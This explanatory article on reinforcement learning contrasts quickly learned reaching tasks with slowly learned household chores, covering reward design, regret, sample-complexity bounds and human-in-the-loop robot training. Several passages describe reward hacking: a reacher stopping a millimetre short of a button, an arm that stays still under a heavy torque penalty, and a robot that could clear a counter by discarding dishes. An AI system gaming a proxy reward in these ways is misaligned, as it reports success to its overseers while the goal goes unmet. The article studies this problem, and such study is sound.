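# Why simple goals are learned quickly and complex real-world goals slowly: action spaces, feedback and reward specification

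## Two difficulties: stating a goal and learning it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program that may control a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in later attempts. How long this takes depends heavily on the goal. An agent can learn to bring a robot arm to a point within hours, while no robot yet keeps a house in order reliably. Housework is harder to learn because it takes longer and success is rare. It is also harder for a person to turn into a reward in the first place. People easily confuse these two difficulties because the goals they care about most tend to have both.

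### An arm that must touch a target

*Reacher*, a practice task in the open-source software library Gymnasium, is small enough to describe in full. A simulated arm with two joints moves in a plane, and its free end, the fingertip, must reach a randomly placed target. At every step, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation in ten numbers: the sine and cosine of each joint's angle, the speed at which each joint turns, the target's two coordinates, and the gap between fingertip and target along each axis. The agent then picks an action, which in this task is a pair of torques (turning forces), one per joint, each between −1 and 1 newton-metre. The action space is the set of all pairs it could pick. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule.

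The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number for what it does. For the arm it fits on one line:

reward = −(distance from fingertip to target) − 0.1 × (torque₁² + torque₂²)

The second term discourages violent movement. The highest possible reward for a step is zero, which requires the fingertip to rest on the target with the motors off.

Suppose the fingertip starts 15 centimetres from the target and the policy picks torques of 0.5 and −0.5. The arm swings and the distance falls to 13.5 centimetres. The reward for that step is −0.135 − 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.25), or −0.185. The agent then receives the new state and picks again, repeating this for 50 steps of 0.02 seconds each. Those 50 steps are one episode, a single attempt at the task, and the sum of their rewards is the return. For simplicity, suppose the fingertip reaches the target in ten equal steps at the same effort, then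 stays there and applies no more torque. The distances add up to 0.675 and the effort penalties to 0.5, so the return is about −1.2. An arm that never moves receives a reward of −0.15 at every step, for a return of −7.5.

An untrained policy is more or less random, so the arm flails. One common family of learning methods compares the return that followed a torque with the usual return from similar states. The method makes that torque more likely if the return was higher and less likely if it was lower. Over many episodes of these small corrections, the arm learns to reach.

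### Measuring how fast an agent learns

The arm learns online, meaning that it learns while acting, from data its own actions produce. If it never swings to the left, it gathers no evidence about what happens there. It therefore has to divide its attempts between actions that have worked so far and actions it knows little about. Theorists describe the size of such a problem by the number of states (S), actions (A), steps per episode (H) and episodes (K). MO-Gymnasium's *mo reacher*, a variant of the arm, allows each of the two joints only full torque in either direction or none, so A = 3 × 3 = 9. Episodes usually last 50 steps, so H = 50. The arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, so S is finite only if they are rounded.

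Two measures of learning speed recur in the literature. Regret is the total reward lost, over all episodes so far, by not having acted optimally from the start. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

Regret(K) = Σ [V\*(sₖ) − Vₖ(sₖ)], summed over episodes k = 1 to K

where sₖ is the state in which episode k begins, V\* is the return that the best policy can expect from there, and Vₖ is the return that the agent's current policy can expect. If −1.2 is the best anyone could do in the episode above, a motionless arm adds 6.3 to the regret. Sample complexity is the number of episodes the agent needs in order to find a policy within a stated distance ε of the best one, with a stated probability.

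Regret and sample complexity can rank the same learners differently. Suppose one learner falls short of the best return by 0.2 in every episode and never improves, while another falls short by 6.3 in each of its first 100 episodes and then acts perfectly. After 1,000 episodes the first has a regret of 200 and the second 630. Yet with ε set at 0.1, the second learner is within ε of the best return after 100 episodes and the first never is. The first learner's regret also keeps growing, and overtakes the second's after episode 3,150. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on exploration, notes that low regret does not imply low sample complexity, nor the reverse, though it defines sample complexity slightly differently, as the number of steps on which the shortfall exceeds ε. Which measure matters depends on where the learner practises. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) ties measures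 like sample complexity to cases in which all the time goes into learning and only the final policy counts. A simulated arm is such a case. For a robot that practises in somebody's home, regret is the better guide, because the robot can break real plates while it learns.

Both measures compare the agent with the best policy for the reward it has, whether or not that policy achieves the goal. Convergence is also defined by the reward, as the point at which further training barely changes the policy's score on it. Suppose the goal is to press a button. A policy that always stops the fingertip one millimetre short loses 0.001 per step, or 0.05 per episode. Its return is close to perfect and further training can barely improve it, but it never presses the button.

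A badly chosen weight does more damage. Gymnasium lets the user change the torque term's weight from 0.1. At a weight of 1,000, the ten-step swing above would add 5,000 to the torque penalty and take less than 7.5 off the distance penalty. The best policy under that reward hardly moves the arm. An agent that finds this policy has converged and has near-zero regret per episode, but it fails at the goal every time. Both rewards are proxy rewards, which only partly match the goal they stand in for. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on a proxy but fails at the goal.

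### Four cases

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. It proposes training a model on a user's feedback to supply the reward, while simultaneously training the agent on that reward. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) similarly lists poorly specified reward functions separately from scarce samples and high-dimensional state and action spaces among its nine obstacles.

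Two thought experiments help to tell which difficulty a given goal has. If a machine could instantly find the best policy for any reward, any difficulty that remained would be in stating the goal. If a perfect judge could score every outcome exactly as the person who set the goal would on full reflection, any difficulty that remained would be in learning it. The two difficulties vary separately, which gives four cases, since a goal can be easy or hard to state and easy or hard to learn.

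| | Quick to learn | Slow to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to state** | Bring a fingertip to a point. One formula states the goal, and every step brings a new distance. | Win at Go; open a combination lock. One rule settles success, but the agent learns the result only at the end. |
| **Hard to state** | Write in a polite tone, for a pretrained language model. Nobody has a formula, but people can supply examples or judge the results. | Keep a kitchen in order. No complete test exists, the work is long, and practice is slow and costly. |

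Opening a combination lock is a goal that is easy to state but slow to learn. The reward is 1 if the shackle opens and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, because it gives the agent no signal of partial progress. Four dials of ten digits have 10,000 combinations, and each failed try rules out only one. An agent that never repeats a combination needs about 5,000 tries on average, which takes roughly seven hours at five seconds a try. Adding a fifth dial raises the average to about seventy hours but makes the goal no harder to state.

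The board game Go is slow to learn for a different reason. The rules determine the winner at the end, but as Leike and colleagues point out, the learner still has to work out which moves led to the win. "Slow" here means that learning takes many episodes, which in Go are games. A program can play a great many games against itself in a day, but a robot in a house can't repeat its task that often.

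Politeness, by contrast, is hard to specify but fairly quick to learn. A reward that counts the word "please" would pass a good deal of sarcasm, and any longer list of rules would also have gaps. But most readers recognise a rude letter when they see one, and a pretrained language model, a program that has learned to predict text from a vast stock of human writing, can already produce polite sentences before anyone rewards it for them. Training only needs to make it produce them more often. However, Leike and colleagues assume, without experimental evidence, that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They argue by analogy that machines have learned to tell cats from dogs from enough labelled pictures, even though nobody can define either animal by formula. The speed of learning also depends on the learner. A network that starts from random numbers and has never processed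 a sentence would be about as far from a polite tone as from any other.

### The kitchen

A robot that keeps a family's kitchen in order has to clear the table, load the dishwasher, put food away and wipe the counters every day. Each of the terms that described the arm well is awkward to apply to this robot.

The state no longer fits in ten numbers or a single camera image. Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics, quoted in WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, says that a robot carrying a plate from the table to the dishwasher needs a durable representation of the home, because objects and rooms keep leaving its view. According to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), similar views may also call for different actions at different stages of a chore. A plate on the counter, for example, may be on its way to the dishwasher or the table. It is also unclear whether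 an episode ends after the washing-up, at bedtime, or never.

The reward is the hardest part to specify. The rule "nothing on the counter" fails because a robot could satisfy it by throwing the dishes away. A better rule needs exceptions for the toaster, the pot that somebody left to soak, and the mug whose owner will be back in a minute. Two families would write different lists of exceptions, and each would accept many different arrangements as orderly. Keeping a kitchen in order is an open-ended goal, meaning that it has many acceptable outcomes and no complete, mechanical test of success. A robot can also go wrong in many ways. Leike and colleagues remark that an agent choosing music for a user has fewer chances to do damage than one cleaning a room.

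The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest for robots in simulated homes, gives some indication of how much difficulty a perfectly stated goal would remove, because its organisers have already specified the goals. Each chore comes with a list of conditions that a program can check, and an attempt succeeds fully only if all of them hold. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the 2026 edition, which has 100 chores and a robot with eighteen joints in its torso and arms, plus a moving base and two grippers. Entrants can use 20,000 demonstrations for training, about 1,950 hours of people steering the robot through the chores. According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the chores in the 2025 edition took 6.6 minutes on average. That is about 400 times as long as one episode of the arm.

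With the goals spelled out and all that help, the system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) completed 454 of 1,000 attempts on the public test set and met 64% of the conditions on average, according to its developers' records. *Openpi Comet* (2025) reported a much lower partial-credit score of 0.25 in the 2025 contest, though on half as many chores and with a looser time limit. Because the entrants had demonstrations to copy, the figures do not show how many episodes pure trial and error would take. They do show that the kitchen would stay hard even with a perfect checklist. A real kitchen has no such checklist, so the difficulties of stating the goal and learning it both apply in full.

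### What "simple" can mean

The claim that simple goals are learned quickly sounds plausible partly because "simple" can mean several things, and the arm's task is simple in most of these senses. A goal can be simple because its description is short, because it takes few steps to reach, because there are few actions to choose from, or because success is easy to check.

Outside the arm example, describing a goal, reaching it and checking it can differ in difficulty. The lock has a short description, a short path and a trivial check, but learning to open it is slow because there are so many combinations. The goal of Go is also short to describe, and any player can check the result, but the path runs to hundreds of moves, with 361 points open to the first. Politeness is easy for a reader to check but has no short description. "Keep the kitchen in order" is a short description only for a listener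 who already knows what order is, and a test of it that a program could run would be very long. Some parts of this goal are also harder to check than others, since a person glancing around the kitchen can see a dirty pan but can't tell how long the milk stood out before the robot put it back.

The claim that simple goals are learned quickly is false if "simple" means "short to describe", as adding one more dial to the lock shows. Turning on a radio is among the shortest chores in BEHAVIOR, yet the five systems that *RoboHarness* (2026) compares scored from 0.15 to 1.00 on it, though over only a handful of trials. The claim is more plausible for goals with a short path, few relevant actions and a check that registers progress at every step.

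How simple a goal is also depends on the learner. Figure, a Californian robotics company, tested its humanoid robot on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports the company's claim that prior training on records of human behaviour raised the share of whole tasks completed to 56%, from 9% for a similar model that started from scratch. Nobody outside the company has reviewed those numbers. If they hold up, prior training made the same three chores several times easier for the robot.

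## What makes a reaching task easy to state and quick to learn

The two-joint arm learns quickly partly because the designers of its task removed most of what makes reaching hard. The same is true of FetchReach, a three-dimensional task that OpenAI introduced in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018). In FetchReach, a simulated seven-joint arm must bring its gripper to a random point in space. The table compares the two tasks, using the specifications in Gymnasium and the Farama Foundation's *Reach*.

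| | Reacher | FetchReach |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Exact coordinates, plus the gap to the fingertip | Exact coordinates, plus the gripper's own position |
| **Reward** | Minus the distance, minus a small charge for effort | −1 per step, or 0 within 5 cm of the target; in a second version, minus the distance |
| **Action** | Two torques | A shift of the gripper along three axes |
| **Episode** | 50 steps (1 second) | 50 steps (2 seconds) |
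| **Start** | Arm almost straight and almost still | Gripper at the same point every time |
| **Range of targets** | A circle with a radius of 20 cm | Up to 15 cm from the start along each axis |

Known coordinates make the goal easy to state because they give an exact distance to the target and, with FetchReach's 5-centimetre limit, an exact test of success. A robot that has to touch a mug on a real table must first find the mug in a camera image, so its distance from the mug is only an estimate and its test of success can be wrong.

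Other conveniences speed up learning. Each episode lasts only one or two seconds, so few actions could have caused the result. After each episode, the simulator instantly returns the arm to its starting position. In FetchReach, the simulator also calculates the joint angles needed for each movement of the gripper, which the agent would otherwise have to learn.

Chance also helps the policy learn. The targets in FetchReach fill a cube with 30-centimetre sides, and the gripper succeeds anywhere within 5 centimetres of the target. A sphere of that radius takes up 1.9% of the cube, so the gripper starts on target in about one episode in fifty. Random movement carries it to other targets, so the initial success rate (how often the untrained policy reaches the goal by chance) is well above zero.

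Plappert and colleagues call FetchReach "very easy to learn" and warn that even partly broken programs sometimes learn it. They trained agents with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates the return that will follow. They ran it with and without hindsight replay, which stores an attempt again as if the target had been a point the arm did reach. They also compared a sparse reward with a dense one, which reflects progress toward the target. All four combinations solved the task.

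Pushing a box to a target was harder, even with the same arm, 50 steps and 5-centimetre test. Agents with hindsight replay did clearly better than those without. This is probably because a randomly moving gripper seldom touches the box, let alone pushes it to the right place. The number of joints is a poor guide to how hard a task is to learn. The same report includes a simulated hand with 20 independently controlled joints. Bringing its five fingertips to given positions was "relatively easy to learn", but no agent fully mastered turning a pen with the same joints.

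### Moving the targets

Lewis, Moll and Kavraki (2019), in *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how much of this ease comes from where the targets are. They simulated the UR5, a commercial arm with six joints, and let the agent control two to six of them. Each action was a list of joint angles for the arm to move to. An episode lasted up to 100 steps, or two simulated seconds, and ended early if the tip of the arm came within 10 centimetres of the target.

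Lewis and colleagues used DDPG with hindsight replay and kept its settings the same throughout. Each run consisted of 20,000 episodes and took about 72 hours on a rented server. They repeated every set-up five times. After every 100 episodes, they tested the policy on 100 targets with random exploration switched off.

They first drew targets from everywhere the arm could reach. With two joints, the agent learned a highly capable policy. With three to six joints, success levelled off at about 40%. When they restricted the targets to a 90 by 80 by 40 centimetre box around the arm's base, success was about 20%. Allowing any target less than 40 centimetres above the ground gave the same result. But when the targets lay in a box half a metre from the base, success rose to nearly 100% within 1,000 episodes. This happened in all five runs with three joints and in four of the five with six, while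 in the remaining run the agent lost what it had learned.

The size of the boxes does not seem to explain the difference. The far box has a little under half the volume of the near one (0.128 against 0.288 cubic metres). Lewis and colleagues also tried a far box one metre high, with a volume of 0.32 cubic metres, and success was about as high as before. The arm can't reach all of the taller box, so the comparison is rough, but location evidently mattered more than volume.

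The position of the targets mattered far more than the number of joints. Moving the targets changed the success rate by a factor of five. Going from three joints to six barely changed the final success rate, although learning took longer with six when the targets were near the base.

Lewis and colleagues mapped where two policies succeeded after learning the same three-joint task with the same settings. Each policy hit nearly every target in some regions and did much worse in others, and the regions differed between the two. A success rate of 40% therefore did not mean that the arm had a 40% chance of hitting any given target. They explain that a single policy can cover a small region but struggles when different regions call for different movements. They suspect that this accounts for some earlier successes in robot learning, because the usual benchmarks keep their targets in a small region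 away from the base.

The comparison between the two boxes is the most reliable part of the experiment because the arm began in the same pose for both. It began in a different pose when the targets came from the whole workspace, so the 40% is harder to compare with the other figures. The finding about joints is weaker than it looks because the UR5's last three joints mainly turn the hand, and only the hand's position counted, so controlling them added few choices that mattered. It is also unclear whether other algorithms would behave in the same way. Even with DDPG, the agent succeeded at a noticeable rate only when it chose joint angles rather than speeds or torques.

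The reward may also have contributed to the failures. It included a bonus of 100 for reaching the target and subtracted the square of each joint angle the agent requested. Holding one joint at a right angle incurred a penalty of about 2.5 per step, more than the penalty for being two metres from the target. If targets near the base require the arm to fold up, the joint-angle penalty could have made them harder to learn.

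### Three rewards for the same reach

The reward also affects how fast an arm learns to reach and how well it reaches in the end. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three rewards for a two-joint arm, with 30 training runs for each. They made this comparison with a large target and again with a small one.

The *distance reward* was minus the distance from the fingertip to the target, or 1 when the fingertip was inside the target. The *contact reward* was 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. The *time reward* was −1 at every step until the fingertip came almost to rest in the target, which ended the episode. Maximising the time reward means arriving as soon as possible, and this reward can be computed without measuring distance.

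Under the time reward, an arm that ran out of time moved to a new starting position and tried again to reach the same target. The agent also received a penalty for each reset, since resetting a real robot takes time. For example, if the limit is 100 steps and the reset penalty is 20, an agent that runs out of time three times and then succeeds in 25 steps receives a return of −(3 × 120 + 25), or −385.

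The agents learned fastest with the distance reward and almost as fast with the contact reward. Learning was slower and varied more between runs with the time reward, but it produced the best policies. They reached the large target about three times as fast as the other policies and the small target about twice as fast, and they stayed inside it for longer.

On the small target, the policies trained on the time reward also earned more of the distance reward than the policies trained on the distance reward itself. The better behaviour scored higher under the distance reward, but the agents trained on that reward failed to find that behaviour. Their difficulty was therefore at least partly in learning, even though the goal was easy to state and they had improved quickly at first.

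The three set-ups differed in more than the reward. Only the time reward required the arm to stop, and only its episodes ended on success, so the agent started new episodes more often. Some of the time reward's advantage may come from these differences. The advantage was also much smaller on two real arms, where policies trained on the time reward were only marginally faster than those trained on a dense reward.

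### Chance hits as a predictor

The time reward gives the same penalty for every step until the first success, so an agent that never hits the target has no evidence of which actions are better. Vasan and colleagues therefore counted how often an untrained policy hit the target by chance in 20,000 steps. They varied this number by changing the time limit in simulated reaching tasks and in a game of catching a ball in a cup. Agents generally learned better in the set-ups with more chance hits. Their rule of thumb is that ten hits in 20,000 steps are enough.

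The threshold of ten hits per 20,000 steps depends on how their learner uses its memory. It stores the last 100,000 steps and learns from random batches of 256. At that rate, a full memory contains about 50 hits, so the average batch contains 256 × 50 / 100,000 = 0.128 hits, and about one batch in eight includes a hit. A learner with a larger memory or different batches would probably need a different threshold.

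Vasan and colleagues then applied the rule to four real robots, which learned from camera images without any demonstrations.

| Robot and task | Test of success | Chance hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps | Hours of robot experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: bring the camera close to a bean bag | Bag covers over 12% of the image | 7.8 to 13.0, depending on time limit | 60,000 | 1.1 |
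| UR5 arm: move to a red blob on a screen | Blob covers over 1.5% of the image | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Create, a wheeled robot: drive to a green sticky note | Note covers at least 20% of the image | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot: find its charger | Charger symbol is centred and covers about 25% of the image | 11 | 160,000 | 4.4 |

Agents learned all four tasks, in five runs each. The hours exclude resets and battery charging. The figure for the Franka arm comes from the paper, although 60,000 steps at 25 steps per second would take only 40 minutes.

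None of the robots received the coordinates of its target, so the test counted pixels instead of measuring the exact distance. This test is still easy to write. It is a proxy, since another large green object might be mistaken for the sticky note, but it worked in a laboratory that contained only the intended targets.

The Franka results also show why longer attempts aren't always better. In 20,000 steps, the untrained arm hit the bean bag 12.6 times with a limit of 3 seconds per attempt, but only 7.8 times with a limit of 30 seconds. Roughly one in four long attempts succeeded, compared with one in twenty short ones. But the arm could make far fewer long attempts in the same number of steps, and it spent more time stuck in unhelpful positions. The drawback of short attempts on a real robot is that each failed one requires a reset.

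Counting chance hits took between 13 and 33 minutes per robot, so the initial success rate can be checked quickly before training. However, the robot experiments only partly test the rule, because Vasan and colleagues chose time limits that they expected to give enough hits. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks far below the threshold, which include many useful ones. For example, a robot that moves at random for 20,000 steps is very unlikely to plug in a network cable even once.

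### Harder tasks on real robots

Researchers have since trained robots on tasks of this kind, mostly by using human help instead of relying on chance. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential example, a system called HIL-SERL that taught robot arms to assemble parts of a computer, fit a timing belt and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. The robots achieved near-perfect success on nearly all the tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

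Luo's robots trained for about as long as Vasan's robots took to learn to approach a coloured object, but they had much more help. A person first demonstrated each task, usually 20 to 30 times. During training, the person watched and took over with a hand controller when the robot was going wrong. Half of every training batch came from the demonstrations, so the learner had examples of success from the start. The robots also used a vision network already trained on a large collection of photographs. Training time is therefore a poor measure of a task's difficulty unless the help is counted too.

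On average, the robots' success rate was about twice that of robots trained by imitation on the same amount of human data. According to Luo and colleagues, the corrections were crucial for tasks that are hard to learn from scratch.

Work from 2026 uses much the same method. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of its five real tasks with 20 successful demonstrations and continues with human corrections. *Q-OIL* (2026) uses 10 to 20 demonstrations and one person to correct the robot. Other researchers are trying to reduce the human work. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and 8.6% higher average success on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a single demonstration and a program that makes the corrections. On five of six tasks, this system needed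 no more training time than HIL-SERL to reach 100% success.

Even one demonstration can be enough for a policy to succeed at a task some of the time. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a reward that needs no demonstrations, but its policy still begins with one demonstration for each of 40 simulated tasks. The stated purpose is to give every task a success rate above zero before reinforcement learning begins.

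*AlphaNIST* achieves this without demonstrations. It trains a simulated robot on twenty assembly tasks, some with parts only 4 millimetres across, using only a reward for success. Some episodes begin with the assembly nearly complete, so the robot can practise the last movement before it can do the rest. A simulator can restore this nearly complete state instantly, whereas in a real workshop someone would have to put the parts back.

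Building a test of success also takes more work for these tasks than for reaching. For each task, Luo and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that decides from the camera images whether the robot has succeeded. The robot gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They chose this sparse reward because designing rewards for partial progress takes a long time and isn't feasible for some complex tasks. *DexPIE* (2026) lists other approaches, including hand-written reward functions, labels for each stage of a task, and scores from models that interpret images and text.

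For longer chores, people may judge the outcome. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. After each attempt, the robot receives a reward based on whether it succeeded. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, which gives the robot a measure of progress without anyone having to specify one by hand. Like the time reward for the simple arm, this measure favours finishing sooner.

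The company's robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. On some of the hardest tasks, training on its own attempts and on human corrections more than doubled the number it completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. But the model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which is more than a year of continuous work, so the robot started this training with far more skill than an arm that moves at random.

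Prior training can also reduce what remains to be learned. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), an existing model handles the easier parts of a task, such as picking up a cable, and reinforcement learning improves only the part that requires precision. For inserting a network cable, this took 15 minutes of robot data, and half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the dataset. Resets and other overhead brought the whole session to two hours.

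These methods work less well with complicated hands. According to *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), robots with simple grippers can learn to perform well within hours, but the same approach requires substantially more training for a hand with 16 independent joints. Small differences in finger timing can make an object slip. The simulated hand with 20 joints learned to position its fingertips fairly easily, which suggests that extra joints add much more difficulty when the fingers have to work together to hold something.

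## How the number of actions sets the cost of learning

Extra joints on the robot arms sometimes slowed learning and sometimes barely affected it. Mathematical results on trial-and-error learning help explain why. They show how much harder learning becomes as the number of actions grows, when the learner has no reason to expect one action to resemble another. These results assume the reward function is given, so they cover the difficulty of learning a goal but not the difficulty of stating it.

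### Choosing once

The simplest case is a task with one state and one step per episode. The agent picks an action, receives a reward and starts again. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit because it resembles a gambler's choice among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news website that chooses a headline to show each visitor. Each headline is an action, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Here A is the number of headlines and K is the number of visitors.

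Suppose 60% of visitors would click on one headline and 50% on another, a gap (g) of 0.1. The website has to estimate these rates from visitors' clicks. One try is enough to rule out a combination on the lock, but clicks involve luck, so the observed click rate after n showings is typically off by about 0.5/√n. With 25 showings of each headline, that error is as large as the gap, and the worse headline comes out ahead roughly a quarter of the time. With 100 showings of each, this happens about 8% of the time, and with 400 about 0.2%. Since the error shrinks only with the square root of n, the number of showings needed is proportional to 1/g², so halving the gap quadruples it.

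A cleverer way of reading the data would not change this. Slivkins considers a coin that is either fair or comes up heads with probability 0.5 + g, and shows that for any rule that decides which it is after n flips, the probability of answering "biased" differs between the two coins by at most 2g√n. A rule that is right 99% of the time about each coin needs a difference of at least 0.98, so when g is 0.1 it needs at least 25 flips. The number needed in practice is much higher, about 540 by a direct calculation with the normal distribution. Constants in such proofs are often this loose, so the bounds are more useful for predicting how the number of samples needed grows than for estimating the number itself.

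With A actions, the learner has to gather this evidence for each one, because the rewards from one headline carry no information about the others. Slivkins proves this by first supposing that all the actions are equally good. However the learner divides its K tries, at least two-thirds of the actions receive no more than 3K/A tries on average. If one of these actions is instead better by g, and 3K/A is much smaller than 1/g², the learner's data will look almost the same as before, so it can't reliably identify the better action. The learner therefore needs on the order of A/g² tries. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.1 requires 100 tries per action, or about 1,000 tries for 10 actions and 1,000,000 tries for 10,000 actions.

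### Regret and the number of actions

A learner whose only goal is to earn reward can drop bad actions early instead of studying every action equally closely. Slivkins analyses a method called successive elimination, in which the learner tries all the remaining actions in turn and calculates for each one a range that very probably contains its true value. It drops an action as soon as the top of its range falls below the bottom of another action's range.

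The ranges narrow in proportion to 1/√n, so an action that has survived n tries can't be much more than 1/√n worse than the best. Those n tries have therefore added at most about n × 1/√n = √n to the regret. The total over all actions is largest when the K tries are spread evenly, with K/A for each action, which gives

Regret ≈ A × √(K/A) = √(AK)

up to a logarithmic factor.

No algorithm can guarantee a loss below about √(AK) in the worst case. Suppose that one action is better than the rest by a gap of g = √(A/K). Finding it would take about A/g² tries, which equals K, the total number of rounds. The learner therefore picks worse actions in a substantial share of the rounds and loses about K × √(A/K), or √(AK).

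Over a million rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, this comes to a regret of about 3,200 for 10 actions and 100,000 for 10,000 actions. The average loss per round is 0.003 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. With 1,000 times as many actions, the regret is about 32 times as large, but reaching a given average loss takes 1,000 times as many rounds.

A better algorithm helps. A learner that tries every action equally often and then commits to the one that looks best has a regret bound of about K^(2/3) × A^(1/3) for A actions over K rounds, or 21,500 for 10 actions over a million rounds. That is nearly seven times the bound for a learner that adapts as it goes, though the adaptive learner's bound still grows with every additional action.

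### When the learner sees every result

The dependence on A comes largely from how little the learner sees. A website that shows a visitor one headline gets no data on whether the visitor would have clicked on another. Slivkins calls this bandit feedback and contrasts it with full feedback, in which the learner sees the reward every action would have produced. An investor who buys one stock each morning has full feedback, because the evening's prices show how all the other stocks did.

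With full feedback, n rounds produce n observations of every action. More actions still make learning harder, because the more averages there are, the more likely it is that one of them is misleadingly high. But this risk is cheap to control. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an average of n rewards is off by more than g/2 is at most 2e^(−ng²/2). Adding this up over A actions and requiring the total to be at most δ gives

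n ≥ (2/g²) × log(2A/δ)

where log is the natural logarithm. For a gap of 0.1 and a 5% risk of error, this guarantee requires about 1,200 rounds for 10 actions and 2,600 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of actions adds about 460 rounds. The logarithm of 10,000 is four times the logarithm of 10, so the cost can rise by a factor of four at most, compared with 1,000 under bandit feedback.

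Regret improves in the same way. After k rounds, the least accurate of the A averages is typically off by about √(log A / k), so choosing the action with the best average so far falls short of the optimal action by at most roughly that amount. Summed over K rounds, the shortfall is on the order of √(K log A). Over a million rounds, that is about 1,500 for 10 actions and 3,000 for 10,000.

Slivkins calls the cases in between partial feedback. For example, a shop that sells a song for $2 can infer that the customer would also have paid $1, but not whether they would have paid $3.

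A robot that learns by trial and error normally has bandit feedback. When it applies one pair of torques to its arm, it learns where that pair moves the arm, but nothing directly about the other pairs. A simulator can return the arm to the same position and run a second pair, but that requires a second try. Even the dense reward in the reaching task, which measures how close the arm came at every step, covers only the actions the robot took.

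### From one choice to many

Most tasks take more than one step, and the right action depends on the state. In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) worked out how much harder this makes learning. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards.) They constructed a family of tasks that have many steps but behave like one very large bandit.

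Every episode begins in a waiting state, where the agent may stay until a deadline. When it leaves, it enters a tree of states in which each action leads to a different branch. Once it reaches a leaf, any action takes it to a good state or a bad state, normally with equal probability, and it stays there for the rest of the episode. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives none. Rewards start only after the last possible arrival, so the agent loses no reward by waiting.

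The odds are equal except for one action, which makes the good state slightly more likely if taken at one particular leaf at one particular moment. To do better than chance, the agent has to leave the waiting state at the right time, follow the right path through the tree and then pick that action.

One version has 9 actions (A), 94 states (S) and 50 steps per episode (H). Its tree has three levels, with 1, 9 and 81 states, and the other three states are the waiting, good and bad states. If the agent can leave the waiting state at 16 different moments, there are 16 × 81 × 9 = 11,664 combinations of moment, leaf and action. The number of moments grows with H and the number of leaves with S, so the number of combinations grows in proportion to HSA. Each episode tests one combination and provides no evidence about the others, so the agent faces a bandit problem in which each combination is an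 arm.

The bandit argument now gives the cost. The good state pays out for a fixed share of the episode, so reaching it is worth an amount proportional to H. A combination that adds ε to the expected return therefore needs to raise the probability of the good state by only about ε/H. Detecting such a small difference takes about (H/ε)² tries, and the agent has to look for it in about HSA places:

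HSA × H²/ε² = H³SA/ε²

Requiring the agent to succeed with probability 1 − δ multiplies this by log(1/δ). The full result is that for any algorithm that meets this requirement on every task, there is a task on which the expected number of episodes is at least

(1/3456) × (H³SA/ε²) × log(1/δ)

The result holds under some conditions on the sizes involved, mainly that the tree takes up no more than a third of the episode. In the proof's hard task, no combination is better than the rest. The algorithm isn't given this information, so it has to test every combination thoroughly enough to rule out that it is better.

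For the version with 9 actions, a shortfall of at most 1 and a 5% risk of failure, the bound is about 92,000 episodes. If the agent has 90 actions and the number of states stays at 94, which makes a tree with one root and 90 leaves, the bound rises tenfold, to about 920,000.

When the agent leaves matters because Domingues and colleagues allow the effect of an action to change from step to step. If each action has the same effect throughout the episode, the agent no longer has to find the right moment to leave, and the bound falls to H²SA/ε² × log(1/δ). The bound is proportional to A in both cases.

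### Closing the gap between the bounds

A lower bound can be too optimistic, since perhaps no algorithm can do that well. The same family of tasks shows that regret must grow at least in proportion to √(H³SAK). Until recently, the best algorithms had regret bounds with extra logarithmic factors. The bound for UCBVI, an influential algorithm from 2017, has an extra factor of log K, which is about 14 after a million episodes.

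*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) presents the first algorithm whose expected regret matches √(H³SAK) up to a constant when K is large enough. Like UCBVI, it adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions the agent has seldom tried, so that the agent keeps exploring them. UCBVI's bonus is large enough that the estimates almost never fall below the true values, which requires a logarithmic factor that stays the same size throughout learning. In the new algorithm, this factor shrinks as the agent tries an action more often. Some estimates then fall below the true values, and much of the proof shows that these errors do little harm.

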